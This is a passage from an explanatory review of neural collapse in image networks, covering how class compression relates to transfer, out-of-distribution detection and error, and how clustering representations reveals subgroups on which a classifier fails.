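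The 126 tests are still not independent, because eight of the 14 pairs are RegNets, a single family of architectures, and the v2 weights often share changes to the training recipe, such as label smoothing. Label smoothing trains a network to be slightly less than certain of the right class. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, note that it strengthens neural collapse. The newer recipe could therefore lower the markers and harm transfer through separate effects.

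The markers failed on the larger vision transformers:

| Networks | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Eleven convolutional pairs | 80 of 99 |
| ViT-B/16 | 7 of 9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 4 of 9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 1 of 9 |

For ViT-H/14, v1 scored better on the markers, with an effective dimension of 9.89 compared with 8.32 for v2. But v2 recognised species in iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, with 69.8% accuracy compared with 59.6% for v1. The two versions also differ in a way specific to the transformers, because v1 adds a linear readout to a frozen pretrained network, whereas v2 fine-tunes the whole network on ImageNet. The failures could come from this difference, the architecture or the size of the networks.

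Chou and colleagues also tried other markers, including NC1, the participation ratio and the average distance within classes. Alone or in pairs, these were right in 62 to 76% of comparisons, so some did slightly better than effective dimension and utility. The results support measuring how compressed the classes are, but they don't show that the more elaborate theory is necessary.

The advantage of v1 also depended on keeping the network frozen. When Chou and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks on flowers and cars, both versions eventually reached similar accuracy, although v1 sometimes learned faster.

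### When tight clusters help

Ho and colleagues link well-formed clusters to robustness, whereas Chou and colleagues link compressed classes to poor transfer. These results seem to conflict, but classes can be far apart without being tight, which partly explains the difference.

Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, measured the two properties separately on corrupted images. Their dispersion score groups the images by the network's own predictions and measures how far apart the groups are:

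$$S = \log\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{K} m_j\lVert\bar\mu-\mu_j\rVert^2}{K-1}$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, $m_j$ is the number of images that the network assigns to class $j$, $\mu_j$ is their mean representation, and $\bar\mu$ is the mean representation of all the images. The score requires the corrupted images but not their labels, so it estimates how badly a network is already doing and can't forecast failure from ordinary images.

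Xie and colleagues compared the score with the network's error for each corruption and severity. Averaged over three architectures, the $R^2$ on CIFAR-10-C was 0.97 for the score and 0.92 for average confidence. On corrupted Tiny ImageNet images, the values were 0.97 and 0.73. This is one of the clearer cases of a structural measure improving on confidence, although confidence ranked the CIFAR-10-C corruptions just as well.

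By contrast, a score for compactness within classes was almost unrelated to the error. This may be because a corruption can shrink all the representations towards a single point. Every class then becomes more compact, but the classes also move closer together and become harder to tell apart.

Making classes tighter can remove information that a new task needs without affecting the original task. In the earlier two-unit example, class A had the representations (1, 0) and (1, 1), class B had (3, 0) and (3, 1), and only the first coordinate affected the answer. If we set every second coordinate to zero, the silhouette rises from 0.53 to 1, while accuracy and the distance to the boundary stay the same. But no probe can then separate the points whose second coordinate was 0 from those where it was 1, as a new task might require, because the two groups now have identical representations.

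The type of shift explains part of the conflict. The most direct evidence comes from Chou and colleagues, who also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted images of the original ten classes. Clean accuracy was usually the best predictor of performance on these images, and the relation between geometry and accuracy varied with the corruption. Compression, which had predicted poor transfer to new classes, did not predict failure on corrupted images of familiar ones.

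Tight clusters also help a network recognise that an image belongs to none of its classes. Harun and colleagues trained a VGG17 on 100 ImageNet classes and designed two parts of it to have different amounts of neural collapse. They discouraged collapse in the main part, the encoder, and encouraged it in two extra layers, the projector. They then averaged the results over eight other datasets:

| Part of the network | NC1 | Probe error on new classes | Unfamiliar images accepted |
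|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 2.18 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| Projector | 0.39 | 66.4% | 65.1% |

The last column gives the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepted when set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The projector, which was more collapsed, was better for detection but much worse for transfer. The two parts also differ in depth and design, so collapse may not explain the whole difference. In a small vision transformer, the method reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 90.2% to 83.2%, even though the layer used for detection was slightly less collapsed than in the ordinary network.

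The type of shift can't explain every disagreement, because studies of new classes also reach opposite conclusions. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argue that collapse extends to new classes and helps a network learn them from a few labelled examples. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that on MNIST and CIFAR-10, checkpoints with more collapse on the training data transferred worse.

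The number of training classes may partly explain this. According to the review *Neural Collapse*, Galanti and colleagues' theoretical results require many training classes with many images each, and MNIST and CIFAR-10 have only ten classes. But the published networks that Chou and colleagues compared were trained on 1,000 classes, and the more compressed versions still tended to transfer worse.

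Another possible explanation is the number of labelled examples for the new task. With five examples of a new class, a classifier can estimate the centre of a tight cluster much more accurately than that of a diffuse one. With thousands of examples, a probe can use small differences that a tighter representation would have removed. Galanti and colleagues considered the case with few examples, while Chou and colleagues trained their probes on full datasets. An experiment could test this explanation by giving the same networks few and many examples of each new class.

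*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) proposes that variation needs to be small only along the directions that separate the new classes. A representation could then vary little along those directions and more along the others. NC1 and the participation ratio each combine many directions into one number, so they could miss this difference.

### Finding the images on which a model fails

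Clusters can also reveal which groups of images a single network handles badly. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) studies classes that contain unlabelled subgroups, such as blond men within the class of blond people. A network can have high accuracy overall and still fail on a rare subgroup.

The GEORGE method first trains an ordinary classifier and divides each class into clusters of similar representations. Accuracy on the worst cluster serves as an estimate of accuracy on the worst subgroup. GEORGE then trains a second network to perform as well as possible on its worst cluster.

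It makes sense to look for failing subgroups in the penultimate layer because the readout uses only that layer's representations. If two subgroups of a class had the same distribution of representations, the network would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore implies that the distributions differ, although a clustering algorithm may not find the difference.

Sohoni and colleagues checked the estimates on datasets with known subgroups:

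| Task | Overall accuracy | Worst cluster | Worst true subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds or water birds | 97.3% | 76.8% | 63.3% |
| Blond or not blond | 95.7% | 56.7% | 40.3% |
| Digits below 5, or 5 and above | 98.2% | 92.3% | 93.9% |

Accuracy within clusters revealed large failures that overall accuracy hid, but it understated their size in the first two tasks. The cluster that best matched the blond men contained at least 88% of them in every run, but blond men could make up as little as 14% of the cluster. The many easier images in the cluster raised its accuracy.

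Retraining on these clusters raised accuracy on blond men from 40.3% to 53.7%. When Sohoni and colleagues instead clustered representations from BiT, a separately pretrained image network, accuracy rose to 87.3%, close to the 89.3% they achieved with the true subgroup labels. But on the other datasets, the original classifier's representations gave better results.

The most practical example was a classifier that labelled skin lesions as benign or malignant. Almost half of the benign images contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to recognise. Sohoni and colleagues measured the classifier by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random malignant image a higher score than a random benign one. The AUROC was 0.957 overall, 0.922 without the patched images, and 0.875 when the only benign images were those that had required a biopsy. In 70% of runs, clustering separated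 out a group made up mostly of these harder benign images. Retraining on the clusters left the AUROC on the harder images almost unchanged at 0.876, so clustering helped to find the weakness here but not to fix it.

Later methods form clusters using other information as well as representations. *AIA²* (2026) combines each example's representation with the model's predicted probabilities, because clustering representations alone ignores the model's behaviour and clustering predictions alone can group unrelated examples. *CB-SLICE* (2026) favours small groups that each contain one kind of failure, even if this splits a larger subgroup. For example, it may separate young blond men from blond men with rosy cheeks, since the two groups could need different remedies.

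*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) has a person confirm whether selected examples belong to a failing group, and tests this on models that classify toxic text. In object detection, one image can contain both correct and incorrect detections, so an error score for the whole image can't show which object the model got wrong. Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *GH-ESD* for grouping errors by individual object.
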